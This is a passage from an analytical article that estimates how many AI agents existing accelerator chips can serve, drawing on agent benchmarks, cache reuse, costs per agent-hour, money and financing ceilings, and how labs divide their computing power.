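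The corrections reduce the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second, so the 27,000 GB200 racks together would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. If each GB300 rack produced more in proportion to its faster arithmetic, the GB300 racks would add 12.6 billion, for a total of about 23 billion. Epoch AI gives 20 billion, which is the same total rounded to one significant digit. This estimate involves some extrapolation, because the fastest Kimi runs in the benchmark used far fewer chips than a full rack.

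Epoch AI repeated the calculation for inputs of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first is about the average for coding agents in two datasets Epoch cites, and the second represents long sessions. It set the minimum speed at 35 tokens a second, roughly what users of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 were getting at the time. Dividing total output by 35 gives the number of streams, or requests running at once.

| Input tokens | Output, tokens per second | Streams | Per Blackwell chip | Per H100-equivalent |
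|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 | 70 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 | 21 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 | 1.8 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that these 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. That share is about 8 million H100-equivalents, or 2.4 per chip.

Context length alone changes the number of streams one chip can serve by a factor of forty. Tripling the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens cuts the number of streams by slightly more than a factor of three, but a further fivefold increase to 128,000 tokens cuts it by a factor of twelve. The drop is steeper for long inputs because each input token attends to the tokens before it, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. Attention is a minor part of the work for short inputs but most of it for long ones.

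The top row describes chatbots better than agents. On the commercial platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median agent request had about 70,000 input tokens, which would put the number of streams between 14 and 170 million. Each stream is also a separate request that starts with an empty cache. An agent sends many requests in a row, and most of each request repeats the previous one, so a better estimate has to come from tests that replay whole sessions.

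### AgentPerf and its speed tiers

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that directly measures how many agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware, recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. The test replays these sessions, of up to 200 turns each, on the system being tested. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000, while the median output is only about 150 tokens, according to *AA-AgentPerf*. After each tool call, the simulated agent waits as long as a real tool might take, with a median of about one second.

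At the launch in June 2026, the test had three service tiers for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Three-quarters of requests had to reach the tier's speed, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. To find the maximum load for a tier, the test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then ran a binary search between the last success and the first failure.

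NVIDIA published actual counts for a speed floor of 30 tokens a second.

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |

The floor of 30 tokens a second matches none of the tiers that Artificial Analysis announced. NVIDIA's technical account lists tiers of 30, 100 and 300 tokens a second, but its company blog refers to 20 and 60. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026), a news analysis, gives the only count for the 20-token tier, 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300. The two GB300 figures are consistent, because multiplying agents by speed gives 1.83 million tokens a second per megawatt at the lower floor and 1.84 million at the higher one. If total output is fixed, halving the speed floor doubles the number of agents.

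"Per megawatt" here means a megawatt drawn by the accelerators and their memory. It excludes networking, cooling and the servers' other processors. A whole site draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a megawatt of site power would support at most about 31,000 agents on GB300s, rather than the published 61,400.

The result of 57.5 agents per GB300 is close to the 50 streams per chip in Epoch AI's 25,000-token case. At 35 tokens a second, the result would be about 49 agents. Some of this agreement is luck, because the higher count expected from AgentPerf's agents pausing for tools and reusing their caches is offset to some degree by DeepSeek V4 Pro using 49 billion weights per token, about 50% more than Kimi K2.6.

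Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it now runs each system at fixed loads and reports total throughput, including cached input tokens. Throughput is better for comparing hardware across a range of speeds, but the results no longer directly show how many agents a system can serve.

### Why older chips count for less

An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, while a GB300 counts as roughly 2.4. In AgentPerf's results, the H200 serves 1.4 agents per H100-equivalent and the GB300 serves 24. H100-equivalents, the common unit for counting chips, are therefore misleading by a factor of about 17 when the chips run a very large model for agents.

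Memory explains part of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 0.8 terabytes at half a byte each. Eight H200s hold 1.13 terabytes, so one copy of the model leaves about 41 gigabytes per chip for caches. If the 72 chips in a GB300 rack share a copy, each has about 276 gigabytes left. The gap should widen for larger models. This fits NVIDIA's own comparisons on a different agent benchmark, in which a GB300 rack had up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

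Some of the gap comes from software. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup for AgentPerf, whereas Artificial Analysis itself built the setups for the H200 and AMD's MI355X. Callahan gives the MI355X only 3,551 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second, a twenty-sixth of the GB300's figure. But when SemiAnalysis ran another large model, GLM 5.3, at 82 tokens a second per user, a B300 delivered only 6% more tokens than an MI355X. AgentPerf's early results for AMD evidently reflect the software of June 2026 more than the limits of the chip.

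The formula therefore needs a separate value of a for each chip generation, and N is the sum over generations. Owners can still use older chips for smaller models or for training.

### AgentX and the reuse of context

SemiAnalysis's test, AgentX, uses longer sessions. The company recorded its own employees' work with Claude Code and selected 393 sessions for replay (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). To protect privacy, it replaced the text with synthetic tokens but kept each request's length, timing and overlap with earlier requests. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Each run begins partway through the sessions, after a warm-up that fills the caches, and measures the system for an hour.

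Most of an agent's input is the conversation so far, whose keys and values the chip has already computed. If those are still in the cache, the chip needs to prefill only the new part, such as the result of the last tool call. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* illustrates this with a request late in a session, where about 234,900 tokens come from the cache and the system processes only 1,600 new ones before writing 390.

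The share of input that comes from the cache depends on how much memory is available. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight-chip servers.

| | Eight B300s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 384 | 196 |
| Sessions per chip | 48 | 24.5 |
| Cache capacity in HBM, tokens | 43 million | 22 million |
| Input served from HBM | 91% | 73% |
| Input served from ordinary server memory | 1.4% | nearly 20% |

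The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but room for twice as many cached tokens, because the model's weights take up the same 0.8 terabytes on either server. That leaves about 1.5 terabytes on the B300s and 0.74 on the B200s. In both runs the cache had room for about 112,000 tokens per session, but less of the input was already cached on the B200s, perhaps because a burst of sub-agents displaces a larger part of a smaller cache. Quilici and colleagues measured cache use at these numbers of sessions per chip, which may not be the most a chip could serve at a given speed.

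Reusing cached input greatly changes the estimate for long contexts. The median AgentX request would need 320 tokens of prefill for each output token without reuse, but only about 24 if 92% of the input comes from the cache. Epoch AI's longest case assumes 128. By this measure, an AgentX session is closer to Epoch AI's 25,000-token case than to its 128,000-token one.

Reuse cuts the number of tokens to prefill per output token by a factor of 5.3 compared with Epoch AI's longest case. Arithmetic may fall by only half that factor, because new tokens come at the end of the context and must attend to all of it, while tokens in a full prefill attend to half of it on average. Correcting for reuse would raise the arithmetic limit from 4 streams per Blackwell chip to roughly 11 to 22.

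With less prefill to do, memory may become the limit. At 35 tokens a second, each decode step can last 28.6 milliseconds, of which the fixed delay takes 5. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a GB200 rack can move about 4.1 terabytes in the remaining time. The weights use 0.5 of these, and each session's 128,000-token cache uses 4.5 gigabytes:

(4.1 TB − 0.5 TB) / 4.5 GB ≈ 800 streams per rack, or 11 per chip

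If speculative decoding produced three tokens per step, bandwidth would allow nearly four times as many streams, but the rack has enough memory for the caches of only about 40 streams per chip. Together, these limits suggest a reasonable estimate of 11 to 22 streams per chip for contexts of this length. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could then run roughly 37 to 75 million long-context streams, several times the 14 million estimated by treating every request as new.

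These gains depend on the cache working, and often it doesn't. In one setup that Quilici and colleagues tested, each group of chips kept its own cache, and the software sometimes sent a session to the wrong group. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have. With that share cached, the median AgentX request would need nearly ten times as much prefill as with 92% cached. In a similar test, AMD's serving software reused only 5.6% of the input until a fix raised this to over 96%.

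### The price of faster agents

AgentX also shows how much a higher minimum speed reduces capacity. Running GLM 5.3 on B300s, SemiAnalysis measured 18,357 tokens a second per chip when each user received 82 tokens a second, and 7,160 when each received 208. These totals appear to include input tokens, so dividing them by the speed per user does not give the number of agents. But the number of agents must fall by more than the throughput, because each faster agent also processes more tokens in the same time. If agents never paused, increasing their speed 2.5-fold would reduce their number 6.5-fold.

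The trade-off becomes steeper near a system's top speed. On GB300 racks, SemiAnalysis found that raising the speed by 36%, from 130 to 177 tokens a second, cut throughput per chip by 45%. At the slow end, AgentPerf's figures suggest that total output barely changes between 20 and 30 tokens a second. Agents that nobody is watching can run at these slow speeds, which give the highest counts of agents per chip.

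A low average speed can also hide long waits for the first token. In one AgentX run, a change to the scheduling software raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues regard 5 to 10 seconds as the limit for interactive use. At 59 seconds a step, an agent that takes a hundred steps would wait more than an hour and a half, so a speed floor should cover this delay as well as the rate of writing.

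### Agents that pause for tools

Because agents pause for tools, a chip can serve more agents than streams. If an agent spends time w on model replies and time p waiting for tools, then

agents per stream = (w + p) / w

At 35 tokens a second, AgentX's median output of 444 tokens takes 12.7 seconds, and the median pause is 3.84 seconds. The ratio of total time, including the pause, to output time is 1.3. At 100 tokens a second, the same output takes 4.4 seconds and the ratio rises to 1.9. About a tenth of pauses last more than a minute, which raises the average ratio further. AgentPerf and AgentX already include pauses in their counts of agents, so this ratio applies only to estimates that start from the number of streams.

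A paused agent uses no arithmetic or bandwidth, but its cache still occupies memory. In the example above, a GB200 chip has room for about 40 caches of 128,000 tokens and can run 11 to 22 streams at once. If agents wait more than about half to three-quarters of the time, memory fills up before the chip is fully busy. Serving more agents then requires moving some caches out of HBM.

The cache usually moves to ordinary server memory (DRAM), which is slower than HBM but cheaper. Serving software typically copies each cache there as soon as the chip computes it, so freeing the space in HBM takes almost no time. The delay comes when the agent resumes and its cache has to be loaded back. Quilici and colleagues report a test on AMD chips in which reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. At the same rates, 128,000 tokens would take 1.3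 seconds to reload and at least 10 to recompute.

Moving a cache out is worthwhile only if the pause is much longer than the time it takes to bring the cache back. A one-second tool call is too short. During the median AgentX pause of 3.84 seconds, the memory would be free for at most 2.5 seconds, and only if the software could predict when the tool would finish. During a one-minute pause, it would be free about 98% of the time.

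Keeping caches in DRAM can considerably increase the number of live sessions. AgentX allows most servers up to 3 terabytes of DRAM, which is twice the cache space on eight B300s and four times the space on eight B200s. Because DRAM holds a copy of everything in HBM, a server could keep two to four times as many sessions ready to resume. In one test with DeepSeek V4, fetching caches from DRAM gave 82% more output than recomputing the ones that no longer fitted in HBM. On older H200s, however, Quilici and colleagues found that relying heavily on DRAM led to unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

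During very long pauses, the operator can delete an agent's cache. An agent that waits three hours for an experiment then needs no accelerator memory for nearly all of that time, but it needs one full prefill when it resumes. If such agents spent only one minute of every hour generating replies, a single stream could serve 60 of them. AgentX caps pauses at five minutes, also Anthropic's default cache lifetime. With the shorter pauses typical of recorded sessions, the loads in AgentPerf and AgentX suggest about 25 to 60 agents per Blackwell chip for a large open model, or 10 to 25 per H100-equivalent.

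## What an agent-hour costs and the ceiling set by money

Chips limit how many agents could run, but somebody also has to pay for them. The provider, the company that runs the model, pays for chips, buildings and electricity:

provider's cost = cost of one chip for an hour / agents per chip

The customer usually pays by the token:

customer's price = tokens per hour × price per token

The second product is a sum over three kinds of token. Cached input, which the chip has already processed, costs the least, new input costs more, and output costs the most. The customer's price can be more than ten times the provider's cost, so a ceiling set by money depends heavily on which of the two is used to calculate it.

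### What a provider pays

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years at 6% interest (both assumed), the $38 billion comes to $9.0 billion a year, and operating costs bring the annual total to $9.9 billion. Five years is short for a building but reasonable for servers, which make up 60% of the total cost.

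A GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, or about 2,800 with its share of the rest of the site, so a gigawatt supports about 357,000 of them:

$9.9 billion / (357,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.20 per chip-hour

In SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, a B300 served 48 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, an agent-hour costs the provider about 7 cents. Across the range of 25 to 60 agents per Blackwell chip, the cost is 5 to 13 cents.

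A provider that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses a price equivalent to about $12 an hour for an H100 on Amazon's cloud. AgentPerf measured 1.4 agents on an H200, and an H100 would probably serve no more than that because it has less memory. An agent-hour would then cost at least $8.50, more than a hundred times the figure for an owned Blackwell chip. Most of that difference arises because the Blackwell chip serves many more agents, and the rent accounts for only a factor of about four.

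### What a customer pays

The median AgentX request has 142,000 input tokens and takes about 16.5 seconds at 35 tokens a second, including the pause for a tool. An agent that never stops therefore makes about 218 requests an hour, processing 31 million input tokens and writing 97,000 output tokens. Agents on the commercial platform that Zheng and colleagues studied sent shorter requests about twice as often, for a similar hourly total of 30 million input tokens and 81,000 output tokens.

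Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of the input in these workloads can come from the cache. If exactly 95% does, the hour's tokens would cost the following at list prices.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Price per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $29.40 | $19.40 | $4.80 | $54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.90 | $15.50 | $3.90 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.90 | $7.80 | $1.90 | $16 |
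| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.11 | $0.67 | $0.08 | $0.86 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable general model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 for output and 20 cents for cached input. Storing new input in the cache raises its price to $10, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). DeepSeek charges 43.5 cents for input, 87 cents for output and about a third of a cent for cached input, according to 鉅亨網's *DeepSeek V4 Pro上線 性能逼近Fable 5 價格只有它的2%* (2026).

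Most of the drop from $54 to $25 comes from cached input. Under the standard discount in Anthropic's *Pricing*, Fable 5 customers paid $1 per million cached tokens, a tenth of the normal input price. Cached input made up more than half the bill.

These prices combine medians, so they describe a typical hour. They are sensitive to how much of the input is cached. If 90% were cached instead of 95%, an hour of Fable 5.2 would cost $40, and with 98% it would cost $16. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster at double the token price. In that mode, the agent would complete 1.9 times as many requests in an hour, each at twice the price, raising the hourly cost to about $94.

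Anthropic's published example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 costs 70.5 cents, or 52.5 cents with caching. This includes a fee of 8 cents per session-hour, which Anthropic charges only while the session is running. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, about a third of the number in a single median AgentX request. An agent that spends most of the hour running programs could cost this little, but one that works without long pauses would cost more.

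### Why the price is so far above the cost

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent-hour costs the customer 86 cents, about thirteen times the 7 cents it costs to run on a new, fully loaded Blackwell chip. Real providers have higher costs because they need enough chips for the busiest hours, leave some of them idle at night, and use many older chips. An H200 runs 1.4 agents, so even if it cost only $1 an hour (an invented figure), an agent-hour would cost 71 cents.

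An hour of Fable 5.2 costs customers 29 times as much as an hour of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Model size probably explains only a small part of the difference. Quilici and colleagues place Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 1.75 times as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers evidently pay a large premium for a more capable model.

A company keeps little of that premium as profit after paying for all its computing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Stewart puts its annualized revenue at $65 billion. Anthropic therefore takes in about $1.60 in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, a much smaller margin than the prices of single agent-hours suggest. Much of its computing goes to training, research or free users and brings in no direct revenue, and subscribers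 on flat-rate plans may pay less per token than the list price.

### Prices in 2024 and 2026

METR's RE-Bench gave agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. The paper, which caseymilkweed quotes, reports that an agent used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run and cost about $123, or roughly $15 an agent-hour. METR paid its human experts an average of $1,855 for eight hours, or about $232 an hour. METR also noted that proper caching could have made the agents much cheaper.

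| Per agent-hour | RE-Bench, 2024 | AgentX session at Fable 5.2 prices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 3.6 million | 31 million |
| Output tokens | 62,000 | 97,000 |
| Price | $15 | $25 |

Tokens have become much cheaper, but an hour of a leading agent has not. With 95% of the input cached, the RE-Bench hour would cost $5 at Fable 5.2's prices. The 2026 agent costs more because it processes over eight times as much input. In a session that NVIDIA traced, the main agent processed about 3.5 million input tokens in its first 40 turns, nearly as many as a RE-Bench agent processed in an hour. Part of the difference comes from the type of work, since research agents often wait for experiments while coding agents get most tool results within seconds.

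An agent that costs more per hour can cost less per task. Franzen reports costs from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an agent's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort averaged $12.82 for nearly the same score, even though Opus's standard token prices are half as high. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 averaged $44.70 and scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting. Ord complains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's well-known graphs of task length leave out the cost of doing the work.

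### The money ceiling

If customers spend S dollars a year on agents at a price of p per agent-hour, they can buy

H = S / p agent-hours, or N = S / (8,760 × p) agents running nonstop

If customers spent $105 billion a year on agents, the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in Stewart's figures, they could buy 4.2 billion agent-hours at $25 an hour, enough to keep 475,000 agents running all year. At DeepSeek's 86 cents an hour, the same money would keep about 14 million running. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve 85 to 200 million DeepSeek agents, so at present prices the ceiling set by money is well below the one set by hardware.

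Money is the tighter limit whenever S is less than p times the agent-hours that the hardware could supply. If p is the provider's cost, the number of agents per chip cancels out, and money is the tighter limit whenever spending per chip-hour is less than the cost of a chip-hour. Those Blackwell chips supply about 30 billion chip-hours a year, so $105 billion comes to $3.50 per chip-hour, slightly more than the $3.20 that each costs. That sum would therefore buy all of the hardware's agent-hours at cost, but it buys less than a sixth of them at DeepSeek's list price.

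### Epoch AI's $2.6 to $5.3 trillion

Li and Bye applied current prices to the much larger hardware supply they project through 2027. They calculate that revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of that supply served paying customers. They compare this with the roughly $1 trillion of annualized revenue that leading developers would reach by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. The $1 trillion figure is high if the developers are only Anthropic and OpenAI, since fifteen months of growth at that rate from $105 billion gives about $790 billion.

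Li and Bye's article doesn't state a price per agent-hour, but it follows from the revenue and the number of agents:

p = revenue / (0.2 × N × 8,760)

The ends of the ranges are hard to match. Stewart gives 30 to 170 million agents for all the top models and 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 alone. The revenue range and the Fable 5 range both span a factor of two.

| Fable 5 agents on all the hardware | Price if revenue is $2.6 trillion | Price if revenue is $5.3 trillion |
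|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $49 | $101 |
| 60 million | $25 | $50 |

Pairing the two low figures and then the two high figures gives about $50 an agent-hour both times. The wider range doesn't give a single price, because 170 million agents and $5.3 trillion would imply only $18. The $50 is also close to the $54 calculated above from Fable 5's token prices, so it is very probably the price used in the estimate. This price isn't fully independent of the agent count, because Epoch AI lists agent-hour costs among the inputs to that count.

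At $50 an hour, $1 trillion would pay for 2.3 million agents running all year. The 20% of capacity that Li and Bye set aside could run 6 to 12 million. Customers would therefore be paying for 20% to 40% of those agents, or 4% to 8% of the number that all the hardware could run.

Li and Bye call the 20% conservative, but the calculation also assumes that these agents never stop and that every customer pays the list price. Anthropic's accounts suggest a lower figure. The chips in service at the end of 2027 would need roughly 80 gigawatts. At $9.9 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $790 billion a year. If all that computing earned $1.60 per dollar of cost, as Anthropic's does now, revenue would be about $1.3 trillion a year. That is half the low end of Li and Bye's range, although their range also includes chips that have shipped but are not yet in service.

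### What happens if prices fall

Duane McMullen, a reader, commented below the article that "current prices" is a big assumption when prices have been halving every quarter. Stewart cites research that found the price of a fixed level of performance falling almost as fast, by 47% a quarter. The price of an hour of the best agent has not followed this trend, as the comparison with 2024 shows, but it can also drop quickly. At Fable 5.2's $25 an hour, Li and Bye's method gives $1.3 to $2.7 trillion, half their published range. Competition also pushes prices down. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models provide 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost.

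The objection is sound, so the trillions should be read as the revenue if customers bought that many hours without a price cut, which is unlikely. For customers to buy 20% of the capacity with $1 trillion, the price would have to fall to between $10 and $19 an hour. Lower prices would increase total revenue only if hours sold rose by a larger factor than the price fell.

At fixed spending, halving the price of an agent-hour doubles the number of hours. Once a company has paid for a chip, it gains by renting it out at any price above the cost of running it. Operating expenses of $0.9 billion per gigawatt come to 29 cents per chip-hour, or 0.6 cents per hour of a DeepSeek agent. In a glut, prices could fall most of the way to that level and the chips would stay busy. The money ceiling at today's prices is therefore not a safe upper limit on agent-hours from existing chips.

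However, prices near operating cost would not cover the cost of new chips. Over several years, money limits the number of agents mainly by limiting C, the number of chips companies can afford to install.

### Whether financing limits chip purchases

So far, companies have found the money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. In *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda*, Deutscher (2026) reported a single contract worth almost as much as Anthropic now spends in a year. Nvidia expects $1 trillion of revenue through 2027 from its Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Expects Agentic AI To Drive $1 Trillion In Revenue*.

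The most detailed evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue surged in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend the money to a separate company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and the chips are the collateral. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion of loans, with similar support from Google, pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Together the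 two sets of loans come to at most $45 billion per gigawatt. That is between Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical site and the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given as a possible cost.

Investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. The rate is higher partly because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. On a five-year loan, the higher rate raises yearly payments by only about 8%, so it would barely change the cost of an agent-hour. The amount lenders will provide at any interest rate matters more.

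Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's case supports this for 2026, but it is weaker evidence about larger sums, because Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold within months of the plan and most of the lenders relied on a guarantee from Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, this would take about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would have to back about $600 billion, which it probably could not do alone.

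The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data-center demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require almost $7 trillion of investment. The panelists it convened came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips to rent out. These companies have a harder time raising capital than Google or Microsoft, which can also draw on profits from other businesses, although the largest technology companies now spend about as much on construction as their operations bring in. If money were already the tightest limit for the whole industry, chips would be going unsold, but Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) finds that demand for them still exceeds supply.

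This could change if revenue growth slowed. At $9.9 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year would cover the full cost of about 100 gigawatts, more than the roughly 80 needed for the chips in service at the end of 2027. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, it would reach about $415 billion by then, enough for only 42 gigawatts. Advertising and other businesses would have to pay for the rest, or lenders would have to wait longer to be repaid. Chips already installed would keep running, probably at lower prices, but orders for 2028 would shrink.

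## The share of computing power left for agents

Most of the chips in service do work other than running agents. The formulas account for this with the agent share, s, and for idle hours with the utilization, u. No company publishes either figure for its own chips. Estimating s requires estimating first how the world's chips are split among users, and then how each user's chips are split among different kinds of work.

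### Who uses the chips

The companies that build the most capable models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached this result for five developers at the end of 2025. It assumed that chips start running three months after they are sold, which would put about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. With a six-month lag, only 12 million would be in operation and the labs' share would be higher.

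In September 2026 Epoch AI published more detailed estimates, using a different method for each company. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia sells. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, came within 6% of the first. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimated how many chips the parent company owns and then what fraction its AI lab gets, which involves a lot of guesswork.

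| User at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 4% |
| Google's and Meta's other internal uses | 1.6 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 8.3 | 52% |

The other internal uses are mainly the systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI puts their share of Meta's computing power at about half, based on industry analysts' estimates and Meta's statement in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing serves cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, leaving about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for advertising, maps, translation and self-driving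 cars. DeepMind's share includes the AI summaries in Google's search results, which have no separate figure.

"Everyone else" includes smaller developers, companies that run open models for their customers, and users of AI in biology and robotics. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that China's leading labs, apart from ByteDance, have only 100 to 200 megawatts each.

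The two largest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a growing share of the world's computing power. They used about 18% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and Patel says they are getting about a third of the computing power that comes online in 2026. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, they will have about 28% of it by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects the two labs' computing power to grow about fourfold, which gives the same share. If the other three labs keep their 20%, the five together will have about 48%.

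### What the labs do with their chips

In 2025 Epoch AI used The Information's reporting to estimate that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power, or 480,000 of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, went to inference. The rest went to training and experiments. Spending figures for the whole year suggest a similar split, with about $8 billion of $16 billion going to research and development. In 2024 research and development took about $5 billion of $6.8 billion, so the share of spending left for serving users rose from about a quarter to about half in one year.

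The best figure for 2026 comes from Anthropic's IPO filing and covers the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Both companies' figures measure spending rather than chips used, and the two can differ when some chips cost more to rent than others.

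AI developers spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the computing budgets of three developers with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took about 10% of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

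Chat was by far the largest service for users in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT handled 4 billion messages a day. It assumed that OpenAI's programming interface, through which most outside agents reach OpenAI's models, used a quarter as many tokens as ChatGPT, which would give chat four-fifths of their combined total. That share is surely out of date, since demand in 2026 has grown fastest for coding and other agent work.

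Image and video generation is harder to estimate because the evidence comes from single companies. MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the company's computing for final training runs in 2025, with a wide margin of error. MiniMax earns a third of its revenue from video, so this share is probably much higher than the industry's.

*Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts inference much higher, at about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from one-third in 2023. If the five labs have 48% of the chips and use 40% of them to serve users, everyone else would have to spend about 90% of their computing power on inference to reach two-thirds. That is hard to believe, unless the two-thirds figure also includes models that the labs run for their own research.

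### Practice runs and research agents

Labs run many agents that customers never see. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. When the task is to fix a program using a code editor and a terminal, each attempt is an agent session, and the time it takes counts as agent-hours. Adjusting the model afterwards is ordinary training, so that time does not count.

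Practice sessions may use a large part of the labs' chips. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as inference-heavy, and Patel expects most computing power to go to running models for training rather than for customers. Practice sessions can also run at the slow speeds that let each chip run the most agents.

Agents that do a lab's own research also count, but they may need few chips compared with the experiments they start. In the Athanor study, four agents had 32 chips for their experiments. At 25 to 60 agents per Blackwell chip, running the four agents would take about a tenth of one chip. A larger model would need more, but the experiments would still use most of the computing power. Agents that write a lab's software start fewer experiments, so running the agents themselves accounts for a larger share of the computing they cause.

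Whether to include practice runs depends on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of the most agents the hardware could run should include them, because they use chips that could serve other agents. Someone estimating accidents among the public might leave out those run in a sealed test environment, or give them a lower accident rate.

### An estimate of the agent share

A rough estimate of s for late 2026 requires several assumptions. Suppose the five labs use 40% of their computing power to serve users and 60% for research and development. The 40% lies between Anthropic's figure for 2026 and OpenAI's for 2025. Suppose also that agents use 60% of the user-serving capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic and 30% at the other three labs, that a third of research and development computing power goes to practice sessions and research agents, and that a tenth of everyone else's chips run agents. The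 last four fractions are guesses.

| | Share of world computing | Customers' agents | Practice and research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 28% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Other three labs | 20% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Everyone else | 52% | 5.2% | left out |
| Total | 100% | 14% | 10% |

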